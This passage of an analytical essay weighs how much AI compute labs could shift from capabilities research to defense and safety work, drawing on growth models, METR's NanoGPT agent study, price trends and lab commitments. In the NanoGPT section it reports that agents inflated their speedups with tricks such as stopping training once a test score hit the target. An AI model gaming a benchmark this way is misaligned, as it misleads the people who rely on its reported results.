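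Whitfill and Wu use the formula to ask whether better algorithms could set off an intelligence explosion without additional chips. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1. If σ is exactly 1, it requires φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1. With φ at 0.5, λ at 0.7 and γ at 0.5, the first sum is 1.2 and the second is 0.85, so the outcome could depend on the elasticity. If σ is below 1, φ has to exceed 1. A φ that high would mean that a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

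### What the spending of four AI labs shows

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu look at how companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If compute can easily replace labor, companies should have bought far more compute per researcher. In their model, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute raises the ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, a total of 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

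They estimate the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute in two ways. The baseline uses raw compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labor a good substitute for compute. The other counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, additional researchers would not speed up research unless the number of experiments also rose.

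The results conflict because frontier models grew faster than compute got cheaper. If the price of compute falls by 30 percent while the largest training run quadruples in size, a full-size experiment costs 2.8 times as much as before. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which in the baseline specification means they were switching to an input that had become cheaper, but in the other means they were paying more for an input they couldn't do without.

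Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the baseline, but controlling for the size of training runs completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if that specification were right. The frontier specification depends on a crude assumption that research compute was one third of training compute for every company in every year, because they had a figure only for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of their equation, which helps explain why it accounts for 98 percent of the variation. The one-third figure is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments.

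The labor data are also weak. Headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also assume that all research labor before 2025 was human, which matters more for the opportunity cost of defense. AI agents might be better than people at extracting information from old experiments, or worse at judging which new ones are worth running.

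How much compute limits AI research depends heavily on how well researchers can predict the results of large training runs from small ones. If a test using a thousandth of the compute is reliable, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. If AI researchers kept getting better at these predictions, they would in effect be replacing experiment compute with thought, which would ease the bottleneck.

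### Whether a bottleneck frees chips for defense

Suppose the pessimistic estimate is right and research needs labor and experiments in fixed proportions, with 4 units of experiment compute for each unit of inference. A developer with 100 chips should then use 20 to run agents and 80 to run experiments. Running agents on a 21st chip would add nothing, because those agents would have no experiments to run.

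Now suppose the developer moves 10 chips to defense. If it takes all of them from the agents and changes nothing else, the remaining 10 chips of agents can use only 40 chips of experiments, and research falls by half. If it instead splits the remaining 90 chips into 18 for agents and 72 for experiments, research falls by only 10 percent. Each chip moved to defense therefore still reduces research by 1 percent, even though adding agents alone would not speed it up.

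The 10 percent loss doesn't depend on the fixed proportions. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, cutting both AI labor and experiment compute by 10 percent reduces research effort by 10 percent, whatever the elasticity of substitution between them. Human researchers soften the loss because they keep working when chips are moved to other uses. Duplicated work also softens it, so if λ is 0.5, a 10 percent drop in research effort slows the improvement of algorithms by only about 5 percent.

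The result depends on whether the developer can move chips between agents and experiments. Suppose 40 of the 100 chips can only run trained models. The other 60 can run enough experiments to occupy 15 of those 40, so the remaining 25 have no use in research. The developer could give all 25 to defense without slowing its research, although it might prefer to sell their output.

Many experiments can run on the same chips as AI agents. The NanoGPT contest contributors whom METR interviewed reported that people mostly tested ideas on a single H100 or on Google's Colab service, and used a machine with eight H100s only for final experiments. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and adjusts to its scores, also uses much of its compute to generate attempts, which is the same work as inference. Large trial runs, however, need thousands of chips with fast connections between them,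 which a developer can't assemble from spare chips in scattered buildings. The developer may also have promised some capacity to customers. Some chips may therefore be good for agents but poor for big experiments, though they are probably a small share of a developer's stock.

OpenAI's behavior also suggests that companies can shift chips toward AI labor. OpenAI increased the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference a hundredfold, and it would have had little reason to do so if additional agents were already useless.

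A different kind of bottleneck would free chips. Suppose human attention is the limit, and OpenAI's researchers can supervise only as much work as 15 chips of agents produce. Those agents need 60 chips of experiments, and the other 25 chips have no good use in research of either kind. A shortage of good ideas or calendar time has the same effect. Diverting chips to defense therefore sets research back little if human judgment, ideas or time is scarce, but much more if computing power is scarce, even when agents are idle.

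Defenders could use spare chips that can only run trained models to search for software flaws, but alignment research often needs its own training runs and would face the same bottleneck.

### What AI agents achieved on NanoGPT

METR's experiment on the NanoGPT contest, published in July 2026, is the most direct measurement of how the return on AI labor changes as spending rises. Contestants train the model on eight H100s, and between May 2024 and April 2026 they cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

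METR estimates that each 1 percent of speedup took about 16 hours of human labor, which comes to roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based the hours on two leading contributors' recollections of how long they had spent on six of their records, and on an AI model's estimates for the other records. The cost stayed surprisingly stable while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half, although METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. In the contest's early months, when people could still import known techniques, the same gain had cost only about $200.

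METR then ran six AI models as agents, starting from the record of March 2026. Each agent had 32 H100s for experiments and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR compares agents with people by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both would achieve the same speedup. An agent is better value than a person only on budgets below this horizon.

The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation in training times. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real speedup of about 1.5 percent and had the longest horizon, about $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 percent, with a horizon of about $2,300. At METR's rate, a person with the full $10,000 would have achieved about 4 percent. Until their progress leveled off, the newer models gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of their budget, so the return on each additional dollar halved with each doubling.

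Even these figures are too high. The contest's maintainer judged only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's good enough to accept. Some of the rest came from tricks such as stopping training as soon as a test score reached the target. Other AI systems have made gains of a similar size. *Aster* (2026) reports that an automated discovery system of the same name cut the record by 1.6 percent, after two earlier AI systems had cut it by 0.9 and 1.3 percent.

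Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, close to the 80 percent in the example with 100 chips. METR blames this partly on its own setup, which encouraged wasteful testing by giving the agents constant access to chips. The agents therefore still had plenty of compute for experiments when they stopped improving. A human contributor said that for people, too, "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

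The problem is tiny, though. A full training run takes less than two minutes on eight chips, while METR notes that some ideas for frontier models may need millions of dollars of compute to test, so experiment compute is much more likely to run short in frontier research. METR also measured agents working alone, and people who work with agents might get much more out of each additional chip-hour.

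The horizons are also sensitive to the cost of human labor. If 1 percent of speedup actually costs $10,000 of human work, the horizon of Opus 4.8 rises from $3,300 to $14,400. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR left out the newest models, including Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says needs 26 percent fewer compute steps for similar performance. But METR found that cheaper runs alone would probably not raise the maximum speedup. To raise it, a newer model would have to find improvements that the older ones missed.

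### How much AI has sped up research inside the companies

Measurements inside the companies cover much larger research programs but are harder to interpret. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to company figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The engineers reported only a fourfold gain in productivity, and technical workers in a METR survey put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. The gain seems to shrink at each step from writing code to getting work done, as one would expect if AI speeds up only part of the work.

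AI models have become better at research tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the test fifteen months later.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude models made the ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution. People still supervised the tasks Claude led. The futurist Ramez Naam writes in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that, in Anthropic's data, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic also said in September that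 it had found no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI. So Claude could take over a large share of the tasks without a matching rise in the pace of research.

Later evidence suggests a larger effect. Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. METR analyzed the company's internal data and concluded that the acceleration in late 2025 did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. But the data aren't public, as *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* notes, and METR relied on Anthropic's own index of AI capability.

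Estimates of recent AI progress depend on the index used. On Anthropic's index, the Mythos model represented about six months of progress in two months, while outside estimates put it on the existing trend of Epoch AI's public index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that Anthropic's index contains more coding and multi-step tasks, and he gives it more weight because those skills matter most for a research feedback loop. This is probably the right choice for estimating the opportunity cost of defense, because a developer values a chip-hour by what it adds to the developer's own research.

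OpenAI's data suggest that human attention is still a bottleneck. OpenAI recorded how often its models completed real research tasks without human help, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. According to Naam, the models succeeded 86 percent of the time on tasks of less than 15 minutes. If a project has ten such tasks in a row and failures are independent, the chance that none of them needs human help is 22 percent. Naam estimates that the models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and finds no clear improvement by July. On METR's coding benchmark, Mythos reached the same success rate on tasks of three hours.

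Naam concludes that the feedback loop would have to become five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, a much wider gap than Cunningham and colleagues estimate. He acknowledges that the comparison with METR's benchmark is loose because the tasks are different. The flat trend may also understate progress if researchers gave better models harder tasks of the same length. An agent that needs ten minutes of help can still save a researcher most of a day. But each agent takes some of a researcher's attention, so a developer that doubled its agents without adding people might get much less than twice the work.

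None of these measurements shows how much the last chip-hour adds to research progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to get a better estimate, which is asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If the managers expect little from more compute, the company could spare chips for defense without slowing its research much.

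### Whether automated research would make AI generally capable

The value of research also depends on which abilities it improves. Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that even full automation of AI research wouldn't quickly produce AI that outperforms people in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

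Reed observes that AI models become good at what they can practice. Programmers have left behind huge amounts of code, which is the work itself, but for most other jobs the internet has only descriptions and advice. A model trained on those is like a chess program that has read commentary but never seen a game. He argues that better learning algorithms wouldn't solve this, because the relevant data don't exist for many tasks.

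Reed doesn't think companies can simulate the missing data either. Automated researchers would have to judge success by tests they had written themselves, and even good tests mislead. He notes that the human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench, a coding test. Some information also doesn't exist until customers or opponents react. For example, an AI company can't work out from inside a datacenter which drone design would help Ukraine most. Reed concludes that general ability will have to come from deploying models throughout the economy, which takes time.

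One reply is that people learn new jobs by doing them, so automated researchers might only need to invent a method that lets AI do the same. Reed answers that the researchers couldn't tell a good method from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to test it on. That claim seems too strong. They could train a model on some subjects and measure how quickly it learns others it has never seen, such as a new game or programming language. This would give the researchers a score to improve, though success wouldn't prove that the model could run a company.

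*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, who is more optimistic about practice inside the datacenter. He expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments than exist today. Reed describes building these environments as slow, piecemeal work, in which one engineer may spend a week correcting a single weakness, so automation on that scale would remove part of the obstacle. Patel's main evidence is mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem. But a computer can check a proof, so the example supports Patel's view mainly for AI research, where many results are also easy to check. It is weak evidence against Reed's view of business or diplomacy.

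Reed also concedes that an AI company could recreate parts of the economy for itself, for instance by building factories and recording the workers. He expects this to be slow and expensive, and it would use money and staff as well as chips.

If Reed is right, a chip-hour of research is worth less to a developer that wants to sell AI for all kinds of work, though it could still be worth a lot to one that mainly wants better coding models. A chip-hour spent serving customers is worth more, because it can also supply data the developer can't get any other way. Defensive work would then have to compete with more valuable sales, unless it produces such data itself. For example, a developer that protected real hospital networks would learn how attackers respond, so it might accept a lower price for the work.

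## Why AI labor could become abundant instead

People who expect AI labor to become abundant think the work done per chip-hour will grow faster than the value of chips, so even a huge defensive project would use only a tiny fraction of a developer's chips.

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote Forethought's advice to plan for "abundant cognition", describe defensive work that would be far too expensive at human wages. A contact-tracing app could tailor its advice to each user based on detailed personal information. Negotiators could search a huge number of possible agreements and check how each coalition might react. AI could also assess how each possible change to a model's internal numbers would affect its alignment, and developers could keep the changes that make it safer. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that if AI automates alignment research early enough, the problem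 might go from practically impossible in the time available to "just an issue of devoting enough compute to it". Alignment research would then have to compete with everything else for compute.

### The value of a chip-hour and the cost of a task

People in this debate often confuse the value of a chip-hour, the work done per chip-hour, and the cost per unit of work, which is the first divided by the second. The table shows two ways these quantities can change when each starts at 1.

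| Value of a chip-hour | Work per chip-hour | Cost of a task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 |

A developer that lends a chip-hour to defense gives up ten times as much as before. If the chip-hour does 50 times as much work as before, the developer gives up a fifth as much per task, but if it does only 5 times as much work, the developer gives up twice as much per task.

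The value of a chip-hour also depends on how much work the chip can do in that time. Suppose better models let a chip do 50 times as much work of every kind, and the value of each unit of research work stays the same. A chip-hour is then 50 times as valuable, but a defensive task takes one-fiftieth of the chip time. The task therefore displaces as much research as before, and its opportunity cost is unchanged.

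Abundant AI labor lowers the opportunity cost of defense only if an additional hour of it becomes worth less in research and sales as supply grows, or if AI improves faster at defense than at its other uses. For example, if a chip-hour does 50 times as much research work but is only ten times as valuable, an additional unit of that work is worth a fifth as much as before. The stronger these diminishing returns in capabilities research are, the more the opportunity cost of defense falls.

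### How many copies the chips could run

Developers buy huge numbers of chips to train models and can use many of them to run the models afterward. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of training data, while generating a token takes about two per parameter. The computing power used to train a model could therefore generate about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on.

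Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days. In the next 90 days, the same chips could in principle produce 90 trillion tokens, or about 12 million a second. If one digital worker needs 10 tokens a second, that is enough for more than a million workers working around the clock. Chips are usually less efficient at running models than at training them, because when running models they spend much of the time fetching numbers from memory. But even at a fifth of the efficiency, they could support over 200,000 workers.

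The 2024 essay *Counting AGIs* estimates how many copies of a human-level AI could run by dividing the available computing power by the amount one copy needs. If each copy needs an enormous amount, such AI would change almost nothing at first. If each needs little, there could be hundreds of millions of copies. A hundred million copies as productive as typical American workers would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce.

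Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates about 7 million, which it describes as small beside a world workforce more than a hundred times larger. But defensive work needs far fewer workers than the world economy. If only 100 of every 100,000 worked on safety, the proportion Ajeya Cotra fears, 7 million digital workers would still include 7,000 on safety. Their quality is the main limitation, since current models can't yet replace a good alignment researcher. The number of agents may soon be much larger. In October 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the data centers companies are building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

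In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that falling prices and growing inference compute could together let the AI population, and with it the supply of AI labor, grow 25-fold a year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04, a fall of roughly tenfold a year. Inference compute grows about 2.5-fold a year.

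They then consider the decade after AI research effort matches that of all human researchers. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing, algorithms get 2.5 times as efficient each year and inference compute doubles each year, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year. In their aggressive scenario, training compute doubles each year, algorithms get five times as efficient and inference compute grows 2.5-fold, so AI research effort grows 25-fold a year. Human research effort, by comparison, grows by about 4 percent a year.

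The world has roughly ten million researchers, so 1 percent of AI research effort at the start of that decade would equal the labor of 100,000 people. If defense kept that 1 percent, even in the conservative scenario it would have the equivalent of ten million researchers within three years. This is the strongest argument for the abundance view, because defense would not need a larger share of AI labor.

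But fivefold growth in a year is only about 2.2-fold growth in six months, and the critical period may last no longer than that. Part of the growth also comes from new chips, which add AI labor without raising the work done per chip-hour. And MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure measures only cognitive work. They acknowledge that drug trials, laboratory equipment and the pace of human institutions would still hold back some fields, and several kinds of biodefense are among them.

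### When copies get in one another's way

Copies that work on a single project duplicate some of one another's work, so ten times as many rarely get ten times as much done. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, uses a formula that allows for this:

increase in output = (cost reduction)^0.7 × (speed increase)^0.3 × (productivity increase)

The cost reduction is how many times cheaper a token gets, and the productivity increase is how many times more useful work a token contributes. The exponent of 0.7 reflects the penalty for working in parallel. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the same chips can run ten times as many copies, and output rises by a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5.

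Speed has an exponent of 0.3 because faster copies use more chips. If each copy runs twice as fast at the same price per token, the budget pays for half as many copies. Doubling the speed doubles output, but halving the number of copies divides it by 2^0.7. The net effect multiplies output by 2^0.3, a 23 percent gain. In practice, cheaper models also tend to be faster. Greenblatt guesses that speed rises with the cube root of the cost reduction, in which case a tenfold cost reduction gives about 6 times the output. All these exponents are rough assumptions.

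The formula also suggests which defensive work will take less away from capabilities research. Suppose this research is one joint project, and new models let a developer run ten times as many copies on each chip. Research output rises fivefold, so one more copy adds only half as much as before. But one more chip-hour adds five times as much, because each chip runs ten times as many copies.

AI copies can search thousands of separate programs for security flaws in parallel because they don't need one another's results. They can therefore search ten times as many programs per chip-hour, at half the cost per program. An alignment project with the same penalty as capabilities research gets only five times as much from one more chip-hour, so its cost stays the same.

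Suppose faster progress also makes each research advance twice as valuable to the developer, perhaps because it is racing a competitor. A chip-hour is then worth ten times as much as at the start. Searching a program costs the same as it did at the start, and the alignment project costs twice as much. AI labor is therefore least certain to become abundant for alignment research, although Cotra puts that use first on her list.

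The parallel penalty could be severe. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* summarizes a July 2026 report arguing that limits on parallel work could delay runaway progress even after AI takes over AI research and supplies millions of virtual researchers. A developer could then lend the last million of them to defense with little loss to its own research. Defenders would gain most by using them for work that can be split into many independent pieces.

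### An economy that runs on compute

Restrepo's model shows what abundance might look like once AI can do every kind of valuable work. People and computers can both do each kind, so the amount done is:

work done = human labor + compute ÷ compute needed per unit of work

The compute needed per unit of work eventually settles at a fixed amount, while the stock of compute grows without limit. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts. Computers eventually do at least part of all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would otherwise limit what the growing stock of compute could produce. From then on, output grows in proportion to compute, so each additional unit of compute adds the same amount of output.

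Wages then depend on the opportunity cost of compute. Suppose one more chip-hour adds $50 to output, and it takes two chip-hours to replace an hour of a security analyst's most demanding work. If computers do some of that work, the analyst earns $100 an hour. If the wage were higher, employers would use chips instead, and if it were lower, other employers would offer the analyst more in order to free up two chip-hours. Defenders can't avoid expensive compute by hiring people, because the opportunity cost of compute also sets those workers' pay.

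A fixed amount of defense requires the same amount of compute as the economy grows, so a society with a thousand times as much compute could get the same protection with a thousandth of it. But the need for protection may also grow, and Restrepo counts national security and reducing existential risk as likely bottlenecks. The economy in his model would supply more of both because everyone earns the full value of what they contribute, whereas real defenders often protect people who don't pay them.

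Restrepo then lets computers do scientific research, which makes all other work more productive. In this version, the value of a chip-hour never stops rising. If doubling the stock of compute eventually doubles the level of technology, a chip-hour becomes twice as valuable and total output quadruples. The same defensive work still takes the same number of chip-hours, so it costs twice as much but takes up half as large a share of output.

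The model also has something to say about timing. Restrepo derives the share of compute that science should receive in the long run if the goal is to maximize people's welfare. With one common assumption about how people value additional consumption, the share is:

g ÷ (β × ρ + (1 + β) × g)

Here g is the growth rate of compute, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. If compute grows 50 percent a year, β is 1 and ρ is 3 percent, science should get about 49 percent of compute. If science starts out behind what the available resources could support, its share should start higher and then fall. So even in a model of abundance, research has priority while compute is scarce. The model leaves out any danger from the research itself, and that danger is the reason to want defense early.

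The value of compute may also change abruptly. Restrepo finds that it declines smoothly if a shortage of chips delays automation, but that it can jump when AI masters a new kind of work if the obstacle is a shortage of good algorithms. AI research could be one such kind of work, and automating it might then raise the opportunity cost of defense within weeks, before efficiency gains could offset the increase.

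### What has happened to prices

The prices customers pay for AI work are some evidence of the opportunity cost inside a developer, since the last chip-hour should be worth about as much in sales as in research. The evidence is imperfect because a developer may limit customers' use instead of raising prices.

Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a given level of performance fell on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and rates for other levels of performance ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. Epoch AI warns that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. These are declines in the price per token, so they overstate the savings if newer models use more tokens per answer.

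Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoid that problem by multiplying token prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score in science, mathematics or programming fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. This rate covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Across all models, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two.

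Part of the decline came from cheaper hardware and shrinking profit margins. To exclude the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can run, so competition keeps their prices close to costs. After also excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, they attribute a decline of about threefold a year to better algorithms.

The threefold figure is more relevant to a developer with a fixed stock of chips, because lower profit margins don't make its chips do more work and it can't replace them within a few months. At that rate, defensive tasks would get more expensive if the value of a chip-hour more than tripled in a year. If inference efficiency improved only threefold a year, the AI population that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would grow about 7.5-fold a year instead of 25-fold.

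Zhu (2026) measured a much slower decline in prices in *The Price of Intelligence*, using posted prices for more than 3,000 models and a capability scale drawn from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell about 40 percent a year. Nearly all such estimates depend on how one measures quality, and Zhu's plausible range runs from 10 to 59 percent. The price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

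Zhu could not establish that the cost of a completed task fell at all. The main estimate is compatible with anything from a 77 percent fall to an 86 percent rise per year. Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks AI models, counted the tokens each model uses per task only in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. This limitation is also why Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result reported in the paper's first version.

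In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance was falling 13-fold a year. This is compatible with Zhu's results, because Epoch AI tracked the cheapest models at each level, and Zhu's per-task data cover only 14 of those 87 models. A hospital that knows how good a model it needs can choose the cheapest one that is good enough, so the 13-fold figure is the better guide to what it could save. Buyers who keep using the same model will save much less, since Zhu finds that individual models' prices barely change after release.

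### Why cheap old models don't make frontier work cheap

As the price of a fixed level of capability falls, performance that was recently the best available becomes cheap, but the newest model can still cost more than its predecessor. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price fell from about $30 per million input tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, though the prices in its data range from $0.01 to $150.

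Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models got bigger and produced more reasoning tokens. If the cost of a frontier run rises fivefold in a year while the cost of achieving a given score falls fivefold, the best model a year from now will cost 25 times as much to run as one that matches today's best.

The philosopher Toby Ord points to the same trend over seven years, in which models grew 4,000-fold and the tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Together, these increases would multiply the computation per task by 400 million. That is an upper bound, because many recent models use only part of their network for each token.

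Redwood Research estimates that frontier models cost about 3 percent as much as a person when they complete tasks at the edge of their ability, where they succeed half the time. It also estimates that this ratio has not risen as models improved and the tasks got much longer. At 3 percent, a chip-hour could become about 30 times as valuable before the AI cost as much as the person. But the ratio counts only successful attempts. If failures cost the same, each success costs about 6 percent as much as a person, and checking the results adds more.

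That leaves AI labor cheap compared with human labor, but a defender still has to buy a lot of computing power for each hard task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that a developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, while each long attempt at a hard task has to be paid for separately.

Defenders can often use a cheaper model if they can check its work. Suppose a job has 50 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes the job on 61 percent of attempts, so it needs 1.7 tries on average. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes it on 8 percent of attempts and needs 13 tries. If the weaker model costs a tenth as much per attempt, it still costs less per completed job, but the defender needs a quick test to tell which of the 13 answers is right.

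Plenty of defensive work either produces results that can be tested or is easy enough for older models to do reliably. For example, a security team can confirm a software flaw by triggering it. Installing known patches on hospital computers and checking orders for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences seem unlikely to need the best model available.

Other defensive work does need frontier models. An older model may miss flaws in a power grid's software that attackers could find with a newer one. Alignment researchers have to run the newest system to study it, and they may need an equally capable model to help interpret what they see. Officials would also have good reason to want the best model for advice on a treaty or a crisis, because they couldn't quickly test whether the advice was good.

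The price of frontier performance can fall quickly once newer models surpass it. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. A defender who could wait a year would save a lot of money, but attackers might have the new model in the meantime. In late 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can run, offered most of the best deals at low and middling prices, while closed models held most of the top scores. A defender who needs top performance therefore usually has to buy from a developer that has its own uses for the chips.

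### When AI labor is both abundant and costly to divert

In the earlier example, a developer had 100 units of computing power. When research became four times as valuable, the developer cut defense from 10 units to 4, and the value of the last unit rose 2.5-fold. If better models now let each unit do 50 times the work, those 4 units do as much defensive work as 200 did before. That is 20 times as much defense as the original 10 units provided, and the opportunity cost of each task is a twentieth of what it was.

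Whether that is enough depends on what the defense is for. A power company with a fixed amount of old software to secure would be far better off. But the developer's capabilities research has grown from 50 units to 80, and each unit does 50 times as much work, so 80 times as much research gets done. The developer used to do a fifth as much defensive work as capabilities research, and now does a twentieth as much. If each new generation of models brings its own alignment problems, safety could fall behind even though AI labor is abundant.

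The faster research that makes a chip-hour more valuable also makes models cheaper to run. In a year with three years' worth of progress and a total elasticity of 0.8, extra research effort is about 2.5 times as valuable as in an ordinary year, by the earlier calculation. If better algorithms normally cut the cost of a task threefold a year, they would cut it 27-fold in this one. If the value of a chip-hour stays at 2.5 times its ordinary level all year, a defensive task costs 2.5 times as much as usual on the first day, returns to its usual cost after a little over three months, and falls to about a tenth of that cost by the end of the year.

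This calculation favors abundance because it assumes that the developer values a given efficiency lead no more than in an ordinary year. It also applies only to tasks whose difficulty stays the same. Work that always needs the newest model may not get cheaper. The critical period might also last only six months, so three months would be a large part of it.

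## How AI companies divide AI labor between capabilities and safety

The price a company would pay for research compute measures what the research is worth to that company. Part of that value comes from getting ahead at rivals' expense. Much of the harm from dangerous capabilities would fall on people who had no say in creating them, and much of the benefit of defense goes to people who don't pay for it. The use of a chip that a company would pay most for is therefore not always the best one for society.

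### Private and social value

In the earlier allocation model, a developer moves chips between uses until the last chip in each use is worth the same. A planner who cared about everyone would follow the same rule but value the uses differently.

| | Value of the last chip-hour to the company | Value of the last chip-hour to society |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | Company's gain | Company's gain − rivals' losses + benefits to others − expected harm to others |
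| Defensive work | Company's gain | Company's gain + benefits to others |
| Condition for the best division | The two private values are equal | The two social values are equal |

Suppose the last chip-hour of research earns the company $10, of which $6 comes at the expense of rivals. It also gives customers $4 of benefits they don't pay for and adds $3 of expected harm. Its value to society is 10 − 6 + 4 − 3 = $5. The last chip-hour of defense saves the company $2 and is worth $8 to everyone else, or $10 in total. The company prefers research, but society would gain $5 if the chip-hour moved from research to defense.

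The social return to research can also be negative. If the expected harm is $9 instead of $3, a chip-hour of research leaves society $1 worse off than if the chip sat idle. Society then gives up nothing by taking the chip away from research, and the opportunity cost of using it for defense is its next best use, such as serving customers. But the company still gives up $10, so it would turn away any outside defender who offered less.

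Research can also be worth more to society than to the company doing it. Epoch AI's point that companies capture little of the value of their research implies large benefits to others. If those benefits were $20 and the harm $3, research would be worth $21 to society, more than defense. Much of the disagreement about how companies should use their chips is therefore about the size of the expected harm, which nobody can measure well.

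A company might also argue that its lead protects the public, because a less careful rival would otherwise be ahead. If so, its rivals' losses would partly benefit society. But every company can tell itself this, even though they can't all be the most careful.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its filing to sell shares to the public, says the company is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. In the first example above, the net effect on others is −$5 for research and +$8 for defense. Anthropic would prefer defense only if it valued each dollar gained or lost by others at 62 cents or more of its own. The duty to balance interests doesn't specify how much weight to give other people's interests, so the directors have a lot of discretion.

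In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his account, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. Research would then have a very high private value to Anthropic, even though the company has an unusually strong formal commitment to the public.

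### What the companies have promised

To illustrate how the plan to redirect AI labor would most likely fail, Ajeya Cotra describes a company with 100 of its 100,000 human-equivalents working on safety, or 0.1 percent of the labor. She told 80,000 Hours that this might still be more safety labor than the company had when people did all the work. But suppose the company once had 1,000 people on capabilities and 50 on safety, a ratio of 20 to 1. In her illustration the ratio is 999 to 1, so safety has twice as many workers but has to keep up with about 100 times as much capabilities research.

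Cotra noted in October 2025 that AI companies had not said what fraction of their AI labor, or even their human labor, would go to safety once AI speeds up AI research. She wants them to raise that fraction on a schedule as their models improve, because a large corporation will struggle to raise it suddenly. She also wants them to report honestly how much human labor, internal AI inference and fine-tuning effort goes to capabilities and how much to safety.

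The most prominent commitments since then concern oversight instead. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. That month, the Associated Press reported that six technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could keep all these promises while giving safety 0.1 percent of its AI labor. The promises might still help, since an evaluator inside the company could find out how much of its AI labor goes to safety.

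In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." It disbanded the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to that amount, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. Tech Brew, summarizing a 2026 New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share of compute at about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

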